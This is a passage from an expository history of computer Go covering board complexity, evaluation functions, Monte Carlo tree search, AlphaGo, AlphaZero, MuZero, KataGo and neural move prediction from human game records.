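Chess:   35^80    =  10^(80 × 1.544)    ≈  10^123
Go:      250^150  =  10^(150 × 2.398)   ≈  10^360
```

The estimated number of possible move sequences in Go depends heavily on the assumed length of a game. If no stones are captured, players have an average of about 286 empty points to choose from over 150 moves, but only about 211 over 300 moves. Assuming 200 choices per move and 300 moves gives 200^300, or about 10^690. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that Go can have more than 250 choices per move and lasts about 350 moves, which would make the number at least 10^839.

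All these estimates are far above the one for chess. Even with the best possible move ordering, alpha–beta pruning would cut Go's game tree to roughly the square root of its size, or about 10^180, which is still larger than the whole unpruned tree for chess.

These figures all assume games of ordinary length, so they don't count every possible game of Go. Under superko, players who don't care about winning can keep going for an astronomically long time without repeating a position. Tromp and Farnebäck (*Combinatorics of Go*, 2016) proved that the number of possible games on a full-size board has at least 10^48 digits.

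### Counting positions

State-space complexity is the number of legal positions reachable from the start of the game. It can be much smaller than game-tree complexity because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Allis counts 5,478 positions in tic-tac-toe, compared with an estimated game-tree complexity of 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1, or 362,880.

A 19×19 Go board has 3^361 possible arrangements of stones, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Most are illegal because they contain a chain of same-coloured stones with no empty point next to it. A 2×2 board, for example, has 81 arrangements, of which 57 are legal. The 16 full boards are illegal, as are 8 others in which a stone has enemy stones on both neighbouring points.

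Tromp and Farnebäck calculated the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2.08 × 10^170, or 1.2% of all arrangements. There were too many arrangements to check one at a time, so their program built up the board point by point and grouped together partial boards that could be completed in the same ways. Even so, the calculation took more than 250,000 hours of processor time.

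Chess positions are harder to count than Go positions because it can be difficult to tell whether legal moves can reach a given position. Tromp and Farnebäck cite an upper limit of 4.5 × 10^46. In Vice's *After 2500 Years a Chinese Gaming Mystery Is Solved*, Tromp hoped to show eventually that the number is between 10^44 and 10^45. If Tromp's guess is right, chess has at least a million times as many legal positions as 9×9 Go, which has about 10^38.

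### Size and playing strength

Bouzy and Cazenave tested whether size explained how well programs played. They began with checkers, Othello, chess and full-board Go, and found that programs did worse as the games got larger. They then added 9×9 Go and go-moku, a game in which players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row. The pattern disappeared:

| Game | Positions | Game-tree complexity | Best programs in 2001 |
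|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^17 | 10^32 | Better than the best human |
| Othello | 10^30 | 10^58 | Better than the best human |
| 9×9 Go | 10^40 | 10^85 | Much weaker than the best humans |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | At least level with the best human |
| 15×15 go-moku | 10^100 | 10^80 | Solved |
| 19×19 Go | 10^160 | 10^400 | Much weaker than the best humans |

Several of the entries are rough, but later counts don't change the ranking of 9×9 Go, chess and full-board Go. The most telling comparison is between 9×9 Go and go-moku, whose game trees are about the same size. Go-moku has far more positions, yet Allis had already solved it while 9×9 Go programs were still weak.

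Go-moku is easier to solve because a game can end suddenly. A player with four in a row threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent has to block. A program can therefore follow a long series of threats while considering very few replies. Allis used this to prove that the first player can force a win. For one version of the rules, the calculation took about 12 days of processor time and produced a solution with 138,790 positions, none more than 35 moves into the game. Allis chose several hundred of the winning side's moves by hand, with help from a book on the game, but these were less than 1% of that side's moves in the solution.

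Bouzy and Cazenave argued that 9×9 Go was difficult for computers because its positions are hard to evaluate, not because programmers had put less work into it than into chess. They called the evaluation function the biggest obstacle in computer Go.

Backgammon supports the view that Go was hard for computers partly because its positions were hard to evaluate, not just because it had so many possible moves. Backgammon has more branches per turn than Go, but TD-Gammon came close to the level of the world's best players while searching only three moves ahead. Its neural network evaluated positions well enough that it didn't need to search deeply.

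Board size still affected how well programs played against professionals. By 2014, some programs had caught up with the best professionals on a 9×9 board, but not on the full 19×19 board. These programs evaluated positions with playouts, which are fast simulated games.

Another disadvantage Allis describes is that Go programs can't use a database of endings. Chess and checkers players remove pieces as the game goes on, so there are relatively few possible endings, and a program can work backward from them and store the results. Go players mostly add stones, so the number of possible positions generally grows. This can't explain why Go programs were so weak, though, because Othello has the same disadvantage and programs were already better than people at it.

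### Why Go positions are hard to evaluate

In chess, adding up the values of the pieces, as Shannon proposed, gives a useful estimate because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. In Go, every stone is the same and a single stone is worth little. The value of a position depends on which stones will survive and how much territory they will surround.

The diagram shows the bottom left corner of a larger board. Suppose that Black's stones (X) are safe.

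```
    A B C D E F
 3  X X X X X .
 2  O O O O X .
 1  . . . O X .
```

White's five stones surround three empty points, A1, B1 and C1. If White plays at B1, A1 and C1 become separate spaces, so Black can never capture the chain, and White owns all eight points in the corner. If Black plays at B1 first, White can no longer make two separate spaces, and all eight points will eventually belong to Black. One move at B1 changes the score by 16 points.

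Bouzy and Cazenave describe the evaluation function that a beginner at Go programming might try. It gives Black one point for each black stone and for each empty point whose neighbours are all black, does the same for White, and counts every other point as zero. In one corner position, if White has played at B1, the function correctly puts White 8 points ahead. If Black has played there instead, it counts five white stones and one black stone and puts White 4 points ahead, when Black is really 8 points ahead. Human players would see that White's stones are dead and leave them on the board until the end.

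The function becomes reliable if the game continues until the players have captured all the dead stones and filled in most of the territory. Bouzy and Cazenave measured how long this takes by having a program that used the function play against itself, and compared the results with the length of human games:

| Board | Moves before people stop | Moves before the simple function is reliable |
|---|---|---|
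| 9×9 | 60 | 160 |
| 13×13 | 120 | 340 |
| 19×19 | 250 | 720 |

Captures make room for more stones, so a game can last for more moves than there are points on the board. A search that relied on this function would have to look about 720 moves ahead from the start of a full-sized game. Even with only two choices per turn, there would be about 10^217 continuations. The function is very fast to compute, but no computer could search deeply enough to make it useful.

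A better function has to recognise dead stones much earlier, which can require knowledge of the rest of the board. In the example, White's corner stones are dead only if Black's surrounding stones are safe. If White could capture some of those, the corner stones might escape. Whether Black's stones are safe may in turn depend on white stones further away.

Bouzy's program Indigo evaluated positions in stages. It first combined stones into groups, using small searches to check whether the opponent could cut them apart. It then judged each group by its internal spaces, its room to expand, nearby friendly groups and the weakness of nearby enemies. When it found a dead group, it treated its stones as the opponent's and merged them with the opponent's groups around them. That could change the status of other groups, so Indigo judged the board again until it found no more dead groups, and one mistake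 could make the whole evaluation badly wrong.

Indigo's evaluation was also slow. A chess program can add up piece values quickly enough to evaluate millions of positions, but Indigo had to carry out searches to evaluate each one, which left less time for searching the main game tree.

Programs did much better in areas that the rest of the board could not affect. According to Bouzy and Cazenave, Thomas Wolf's program GoTools could solve life-and-death problems as difficult as those set for very strong amateurs, and found an error in a published collection. But it could only handle completely enclosed areas with no more than 13 empty points. In some late endgames, where the remaining areas no longer affected each other, a program by David Wolfe found a sequence one point better than the one professionals chose. Earlier in a game, programs could rarely isolate a problem like this.

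Go players had difficulty explaining how they judged positions, so programmers could not just copy their methods. Allis thought a beginner who had played a few hundred games would know enough patterns to beat the best programs of 1994. Chess programs also lacked much of their opponents' knowledge, but deep search could often make up for it. It could not in Go, where programs lost even with a large handicap in their favor. Researchers eventually solved this by estimating a position's value from playouts, and later with neural networks trained on large numbers of games, so nobody had to write down the rules for judging it.

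### Ladders and the horizon effect

A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a chain and the other keeps extending it. In the position on the left, White's stone at C3 has one liberty, at C4, and it is White's turn.

```
      Before                    Six moves later

    A B C D E F G              A B C D E F G
 7  . . . . . . .           7  . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . .           6  . . . X . . .
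 5  . . . . . . .           5  . . X O . . .
 4  . X . . . . .           4  . X O O X . .
 3  . X O X . . .           3  . X O X . . .
 2  . . X . . . .           2  . . X . . . .
 1  . . . . . . .           1  . . . . . . .
```

White extends to C4, which gives the chain two liberties. Black removes one by playing at C5. White extends to D4, Black plays at E4, White extends to D5 and Black plays at D6. White now has four stones but still only one liberty, at E5, and the chase continues diagonally across the board.

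If the path is clear, White runs out of room at the far edge and loses every stone in the chain. If a white stone is in the way, the chain can connect to it and escape, leaving Black with many weak stones. The ladder moves one step up and one step to the right every four moves. Starting near one corner of a full-sized board, it can continue for 15 steps, or about 60 moves, before it reaches the opposite edge. The best move in one corner may therefore depend on a single stone in the opposite corner.

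A program that searches ten moves ahead will stop while the white chain is still on the board. If its evaluation function doesn't account for the ladder, it may evaluate the position as if White can save the stones by extending. Two moves later, another ten-move search will give the same result, although White now has one more stone to lose. Programmers call this the horizon effect, in which a program delays a loss beyond its search depth and then evaluates the position as if it had avoided the loss.

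Looking 60 moves ahead over the whole board would mean examining about 250^60 continuations, or 10^144. Searching only the moves in the ladder takes much less computation, since White has just one way to extend and Black has two liberties to choose between. Go programs used fast searches of this kind for local fights. But players can also place a stone in the path of a ladder before it starts, in a spot where it is useful for something else. To find such a move, a program has to examine both parts of the board together.

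### What complexity theory says

Computer scientists have also proved theorems about how hard it is to tell whether a player can force a win from a given Go position. These theorems consider Go on an n×n board because complexity theory studies how the work grows as a problem gets larger. A 19×19 board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move in each one.

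In 1980, David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

One problem in PSPACE is a game in which two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula is true at the end. Since Go is PSPACE-hard, a computer can quickly turn any such formula into a Go position that one player can win exactly when the first player can win the formula game. A fast method for solving Go would therefore solve the formula game quickly too.

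In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that Go with the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest in that class. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2001) explains that any method for solving such a problem must take exponential time in the worst case.

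Bouzy and Cazenave cite these results and suggest that Go seems more complex than chess or checkers, mistakenly believing that nobody had proved those two games PSPACE-hard. Aviezri Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n×n board is EXPTIME-complete, and Robson later proved the same for checkers. EXPTIME includes every problem in PSPACE, so any EXPTIME-complete game is also PSPACE-hard. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) also mentions a separate proof, from before 1981, that chess is PSPACE-hard. The theorems put all three games in the same complexity class.

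The classification also depends on how the rules treat repetition. If players may never repeat a position, a program may have to keep track of an exponentially long history. In 1984 Robson proved that chess and checkers are complete for EXPSPACE under this rule. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. His method didn't work for Go. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space*, made the first progress on this question in more than 40 years. They proved the same result for Go when the problem includes a compact description of all the earlier positions. The version that gives only the current position remains open, so the result under a ban on repetition is stronger for chess than for Go.

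These theorems don't explain why programs of the 1990s played chess better than Go. They concern perfect play from the hardest positions on ever larger boards, while a program only has to choose better moves than its opponent in the positions that arise in its games. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein even doubted that players could easily reach the chess positions in their own proof. Checkers is in the same complexity class as Go when the board can grow, but Demaine and Hearn report that Schaeffer's team has computed the result of perfect play from the start on the ordinary 8×8 board, which is a draw.

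## From random playouts to AlphaGo

A program that can't judge an unfinished game of Go can play it to the end, often with random moves, and count the score. This playout follows only one continuation, so it takes a few hundred moves to compute, whereas no search could examine every continuation that far ahead. Playouts depend on exact rules, which let a program finish the game without human help, and on a final score it can count.

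### Random games

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random samples. *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* (Bouzy and Helmstetter, 2003) traces the idea of evaluating game positions this way to Bruce Abramson, who proposed in 1990 that a position's value is the average result of random play from it. Abramson tried this on 6×6 Othello, and the physicist Bernd Brügmann then applied it to Go. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes a program called Gobble that played hundreds or thousands of random games before each move.

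Gobble gave each point on the board the average score of all the games in which a player had moved there, whether on move 5 or move 50. As the games went on, it increasingly tried the points with the best averages first. After 10,000 games from an empty 9×9 board, moves near the centre averaged about 5 points for Black, and moves in the corners only 1 or 2. Human beginners learn the same rule of thumb, but nobody had programmed it into Gobble.

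A player who moves at random will sooner or later fill one of the two separate empty points that keep a group safe, and lose the group. The captures would open up the board again, and the game might never end. Brügmann therefore had to add one rule, which made Gobble pass when its only legal moves would reduce one of its groups from two such points to one.

Gobble played at about 25 kyu on the small board. Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for beginners to 1, and stronger players hold dan ranks, which count up from 1. Gobble was better than a person who had played only a few games, but far below the best programs of the time. It wasted moves on threats that any person would answer, because the opponents in its random games sometimes failed to answer them. Averaging over random replies overrates such threats, whereas minimax assumes that the opponent will answer them. Precise averages also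 required many games. Brügmann calculated that if scores varied by 100 points between games, finding a move's average to within 1 point would take about 10,000 games. According to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, people did not take the program seriously.

Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* why random playouts can evaluate a position better than playouts that follow a fixed rule for choosing moves, even though Go itself involves no chance. A fixed rule that finds the best move in 90% of positions still makes the same mistakes every time, and a single mistake can reverse the result of its only playout. Random choices spread the mistakes over many different games. Random playouts also measure how easy a position is to win, which matters against opponents who make mistakes but not against a perfect one.

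### Monte Carlo tree search

The next improvement was to remember which moves had worked. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a growing game tree in a 9×9 program called Crazy Stone. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describes the method, which repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, the program chooses moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't stored.
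2. It adds a new position to the tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game quickly, without storing the moves.
4. It adds the result to the running totals of every stored position it passed through.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. A program that always follows the move with the best average may abandon a good move after one or two unlucky playouts. A program that tries all moves equally often wastes most of its time on bad ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, addressed this in the same year with an algorithm called UCT. They borrowed from the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others. UCT adds a bonus to each move's average:

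```
score = mean result + √(ln N / n)
```

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and ln is the natural logarithm. (Programs usually multiply the bonus by a constant, which is 1 here.) Suppose Black is to move after 100 simulations, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Move | Visits | Mean | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
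| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| C | 30 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The program tries B next, even though A has the better average, because ten games are too few to judge B well. If Black wins the next simulation, B's record becomes 6 wins from 11. If B's average stays at 0.50, B will get 34 simulations in a row before its bonus shrinks enough for the program to return to A. When White is to move, the program subtracts the bonus from Black's average and picks the move with the lowest score, since White wants Black to lose.

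This corrects Gobble's tendency to overrate moves that work only if the opponent replies badly. In the small tree used earlier to explain backward induction, White could answer Black's move L with a reply worth +3 to Black or one worth −1. Random play gives L an average of +1. As the tree grows, the simulations use White's better reply more and more often, and L's average falls towards its minimax value of −1. With a suitable constant in the bonus, UCT finds the best move if it has enough time, but the time needed may be impractically long.

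Coulom showed why a program shouldn't estimate a position's value from its best-looking move from the start. He took 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself and compared each estimate with a better one based on twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the typical error was 6.4 points for the average of all the simulations, but 41.7 points, about half of a 9×9 board, for the value of the best-looking move. With so few simulations, the move with the highest value is usually the one with the luckiest results. After 262,144 simulations, the best move's value was slightly more accurate than the average, with an error of 1.5 points compared with 1.9. Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted from the average to the best move's value as the number of simulations grew.

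Crazy Stone won 61% of 100 games against Indigo, Bouzy's program, which by then also used playouts. Against GNU Go, a traditional program with a large store of Go knowledge, it won 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. It usually lost through long tactical sequences such as ladders and won through better judgement of the whole board. Programs of the 1990s had tended to be better at tactics than at judging the whole board.

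### MoGo

Researchers in France began developing MoGo, a program that applied UCT to Go, in 2006. In *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2011) tested it against GNU Go on a 9×9 board with 3,000 simulations per move. With UCT alone, MoGo won 24% of its games.

MoGo then brought back Gobble's way of averaging. Ordinary tree search learns about a move only from simulations that play it immediately. MoGo also counted simulations that played it at any later point, which gave a quick but rough estimate of nearly every move. It relied on this estimate at first and gradually reduced its weight:

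```
weight of rough estimate = √(k / (3N + k))
```

With k set to 1,000, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 after 1,000 visits to the position and to 0.18 after 10,000. This raised MoGo's win rate to 50–60%. The shortcut suits Go because stones don't move, so a good point often remains good for several turns. It can fail badly in a close fight, or when a distant stone decides a ladder.

The researchers also gave each new position a starting estimate, which they had trained in self-play on small patterns of stones. This raised the win rate to 69%, and extra thinking time raised it to 92%. With these additions, MoGo played best with no exploration bonus, probably because the rough estimates already supplied information about moves it hadn't tried.

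MoGo also used rules to guide its random playouts. It rescued stones that were about to be captured, answered nearby moves with common shapes and captured stones when it could. But Gelly and colleagues found that a stronger playout player could weaken the search if it became too predictable, because its errors no longer averaged out.

In 2006 Coulom thought it unreasonable to search the whole of a 19×19 board this way, but MoGo won the full-board event at the Computer Olympiad the next year. Before Monte Carlo tree search, the best programs had reached about 5 or 6 kyu against people on the KGS Go server. A few years later the program Zen reached 4 dan there, which placed it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Gelly and Silver still considered the strongest programs much weaker than the strongest people.

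### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo kept the tree search and the playouts and added two neural networks. The policy network narrows the search by suggesting likely moves, and the value network shortens it by estimating the winner without playing to the end (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). Each network takes in the board as a 19×19 image and combines small patterns into larger ones over about 13 layers.

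The policy network gives a probability to every legal move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved a copy through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. Training made all of the copy's moves in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Silver and colleagues report that the improved network won over 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

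The value network rates a position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind first trained it on every position from a set of complete games, but the network memorised the games because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, after which both errors were about 0.23. The finished network was almost as accurate as playouts by the strong policy network and needed 15,000 times less computation.

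### AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo chose moves in the tree by a rule similar to UCT's, but the policy network controlled the bonus:

```
score = Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the move's average evaluation on a scale from −1 to +1, and P is the probability the policy network gives it. In the example above, A's average of 0.55 becomes 0.10 on this scale, and B's 0.50 becomes 0. Suppose the network gives A a probability of 40%, so that A scores 0.43. If it gives B 2%, B scores 0.09 and the program stays with A. If it gives B 20%, B scores 0.91 and the program tries B next. UCT favours any move it has seldom tried, and a full-sized board has hundreds of those, but AlphaGo spent little time on moves to which its policy network gave a low probability.

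At the end of each path, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. If the network gave +0.2 and the playout ended in a loss (−1), the position counted as −0.4. When time ran out, the program played the move with the most visits, because a high average may come from a few lucky simulations.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the stronger, improved version. This may be because people consider a range of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single move. The value network, however, worked better when DeepMind trained it on games played by the improved policy network.

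Silver and colleagues then removed parts of the program and had the resulting versions play each other. On the Elo scale, which measures relative strength, a player rated 230 points higher should win about 79% of the time.

| Version of AlphaGo, on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
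| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |
| Playouts and search, without either network | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, had a rating of 1929 in the same tests. AlphaGo still rated higher with any one of its three main parts removed, but with both networks removed it was much weaker than Crazy Stone. Its lead therefore came from the networks rather than from an unusually good search. Its strength also depended on hardware. In a separate test with faster games, cutting its graphics processors from eight to one lowered its rating from 2890 to 2181.

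### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in London. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time, but he had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in this match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

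Fan was well below the world's best, but AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, had won 18 international titles. They played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours each plus overtime. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised professional commentators, who said few people would have considered it.

Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, the 78th. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but that its estimate of its chances had not dropped until around move 87. This is a risk of selective search, because if a program explores the right reply too little, more simulations of other moves won't reveal the danger. Plaat notes that AlphaGo also won a match against another champion, Ke Jie, in 2017.

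### The properties AlphaGo relied on

Silver and colleagues designed AlphaGo for deterministic, two-player zero-sum games of perfect information in which only the final result counts. Each part of the program uses some of these properties:

| Part | Property of Go |
|---|---|
| Policy and value networks | Both players can see the position, so it can serve as the input |
| Growing the tree | Known rules give exactly one next position for each move |
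| Favouring high values on one turn and low values on the next | Players alternate, and one side's gain is the other's loss |
| Playouts and training by self-play | Every finished game has a winner |

Judging games only by who won also affected AlphaGo's style. It maximized its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Crazy Stone had originally averaged scores, but Gelly and Silver report that counting only wins and losses worked better. A program that counts this way plays safely when ahead, as experts do, and takes risks when behind.

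Adding dice to Go would make the search tree larger, but the rest of the method could stay much the same. Researchers first used playouts for games of chance, including blackjack in 1973. Hiding pieces would cause more trouble, because neither network could take the true position as input.

### AlphaZero

AlphaGo had built-in Go knowledge, including a ladder check and patterns used in its playouts. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did without that knowledge, playouts, and training on human games, as AlphaGo Zero had shortly before. It used a single network for both move probabilities and values.

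AlphaZero used its search results to train its network. If 800 simulations visited move A 600 times and move B 200 times, training moved the network's probabilities towards 75% for A and 25% for B. It also moved the value estimate towards the final result of the game. The better network then guided the next search. To vary its training games, AlphaZero added random noise to its move probabilities and chose some moves at random.

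DeepMind trained separate networks for Go, chess and shogi with the same algorithm, AlphaZero, and almost the same settings. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program.

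The method was therefore not specific to Go. John McCarthy had complained that chess programmers had stopped trying to discard moves without examining them, and a method developed for Go brought the practice back to chess. But all three games have perfect information, no chance and two opposed players, so AlphaZero's success does not show whether the method needs those properties. The older approach, alpha–beta search, also remained competitive in chess. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its alpha–beta search in 2020, and the program won most of the major computer tournaments of the next few years. No alpha–beta program has had comparable success in Go.

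The playouts turned out to be less important than the tests on AlphaGo had suggested. Removing them from AlphaGo lowered its rating by more than 700 Elo points, but AlphaZero never used them. Playouts had compensated for errors in AlphaGo's value network, and a better network needed less correction.

### MuZero

AlphaZero still used the rules to work out the position after every move in its search. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, had to learn a substitute for this step. One part of its network turned the visible position into a list of numbers, a second part predicted how a move would change those numbers, and a third estimated move probabilities and the value. MuZero then ran Monte Carlo tree search on the predicted numbers. The network only had to predict what the search needed, so it did not have to reproduce the stones on the board.

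MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned model still worked when the program searched for up to ten seconds a move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games without being given rules to search with.

A program can therefore plan well at Go without using the rules to look ahead. MuZero still relied on the rules during training, when an ordinary Go simulator carried out its moves, listed the legal moves in the actual position and determined who had won. Without a fast and exact simulator built from Go's known rules, MuZero could not have played the millions of games it learned from.

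MuZero's model predicted a single outcome for each move, which suits a deterministic game. In 2022 DeepMind published Stochastic MuZero, which also learned to predict chance events. It matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and played Go as well as MuZero, further evidence that these methods do not require determinism.

### Go programs in 2026

The strongest Go programs in 2026 still use the basic design of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, in which a neural network trained largely by self-play guides a Monte Carlo tree search. The best-known open-source example is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019. Volunteers have since contributed computing time to train it further.

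Wu wanted KataGo to learn from self-play with much less computation. The winner of a game is only one fact to learn from, although the game may have lasted 250 moves, so KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each of the 361 points. If Black wins because White's corner died, the network can connect the result to that corner. When Wu removed these extra predictions, the program needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength. Chess has no equivalent, because checkmate doesn't divide the board into points won and lost.

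KataGo also uses some of the Go knowledge that AlphaZero had left out, such as information about liberties and ladders. Wu estimated that his changes together cut computation by a factor of about 50 compared with similar earlier programs. A single KataGo network can play on different board sizes and under different rules and komi, and its search can combine what it learns about a position reached through different move orders. It is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play, though specially trained opponents have found ways to beat it.

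## Human game records, ranks and handicaps

Go players have kept records of their games for centuries, and internet servers now save them automatically. AlphaGo started by learning from games between people, though KataGo learned mainly from its own games. Players also rank each other and use handicap stones to even out unequal games, so researchers could measure the strength of Go programs long before one could beat a professional on equal terms.

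### What a Go record contains

A program can rebuild every position in a game of Go from the list of moves, and the players had no other information about the state of the game. Each move therefore gives a complete training example, consisting of a position and the move a person chose in it. Poker records are often less complete because players who fold don't have to show their cards, which were the main information they had when they decided.

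Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, used the two collections that most researchers in the field relied on. Games of Go on Disk (GoGoD) had about 81,000 professional games, usually with long time limits. They also took 86,000 games between high-ranked players from the KGS server, most played much faster. Each collection gave about 16.5 million examples. Reflecting or rotating the board doesn't change the game, so a program can turn one example into as many as eight.

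Strong players often answer near their opponent's last move, so knowing that move makes their choices much easier to predict. Clark and Storkey cite an earlier network whose prediction accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves. They still left these moves out of their own network's input, apart from marking points where the ko rule forbade a capture. A player doesn't need them to find the best move, and Clark and Storkey worried that a network might learn to play near the last stone instead of judging the board. Such a network would play badly against an opponent whose last move was poor.

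### Predicting human moves

Early programs for predicting moves relied mostly on common arrangements of stones. They collected these patterns from game records and learned how often strong players moved at the centre of each. Programmers added other features, such as the distance to the edge and whether the move captured stones. By 2013, the best of these programs predicted 41% of moves correctly, compared with 0.4% for a random choice among 250 legal moves.

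Neural networks did no better at first. Clark and Storkey describe one from 2003 that predicted 25% of professional moves, and a group of small networks from 2008 that together predicted 37%. They then trained an eight-layer network for about four days on a single graphics card. It predicted 41.1% of moves in the professional games and 44.4% in the KGS games.

Later the same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a 12-layer network predicted 55.2% of moves correctly. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. Because many more of these games were by weaker players than by the strongest ones, the researchers gave the network the rank of the player whose move it had to predict. After training, they could set this input to any rank. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 49% of its games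 when set to 1-dan and 68% when set to 9-dan.

The results below come from different collections and test games, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | Method | Games | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Small neural network | Professional | 25% |
| 2008 | Several small networks combined | Professional | 37% |
| 2013 | Patterns and other features | KGS | 41% |
| 2014 | 8-layer network | KGS | 44% |
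| 2014 | 12-layer network | KGS | 55% |
| 2015 | 12-layer network, Facebook | KGS | 57% |
| 2016 | AlphaGo's policy network | KGS | 57% |

Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo's network learned from 30 million positions and predicted 57% of human moves. They give the previous record as 44%, which was Clark and Storkey's result. But Maddison and colleagues, including the AlphaGo researchers David Silver and Aja Huang, had already reached 55% more than a year before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Most of the improvement therefore came before the final AlphaGo network.

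No program could predict every move, because strong players often choose differently in the same position. Huang, a 6-dan amateur, correctly predicted 52% of the moves in a sample of the test positions, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The 12-layer network was therefore about as good as a strong amateur at predicting moves. The player's actual move was among the network's top ten predictions 94% of the time, which makes such a network useful for narrowing a search.

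### Prediction and playing strength

A program that predicts expert moves well can still play badly. If half its moves match an expert's and the other half are blunders, it will lose. Its mistakes also lead to positions that rarely occur in expert games, so it has had little practice with them.

Maddison and colleagues played networks of different sizes against GNU Go to test how closely accuracy and strength were related. None of the networks searched ahead.

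| Network | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, small | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, larger | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

In this series, networks that predicted moves more accurately also played better, but the relationship was weaker between different designs. Clark and Storkey's network predicted only 44.4% of moves, yet it beat GNU Go in about 86% of games, far more often than the three-layer network that predicted 48%. Clark and Storkey thought that leaving previous moves out of the input had helped their network play. Maddison and colleagues called this an interesting hypothesis but didn't test it.

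Tian and Zhu (2015) give a more extreme example in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, for which they trained networks at Facebook to predict the next three moves instead of one. Their accuracy was only about 2 percentage points higher than that of Maddison and colleagues, but their best network won 73% of its games against the search program Pachi, compared with 11% for the earlier one. Tian and Zhu suggest that some moves matter far more than others. A measure that counts every move equally barely changes when a network improves on the one or two moves that decide a game.

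### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random play and learned from its own searches, as AlphaZero did soon afterwards. It played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Based on that score alone, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate has a lower bound of 96%.

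Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that programs based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score is weak evidence for this by itself, because the program also had a better network design and didn't use playouts, and either change could have contributed.

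For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

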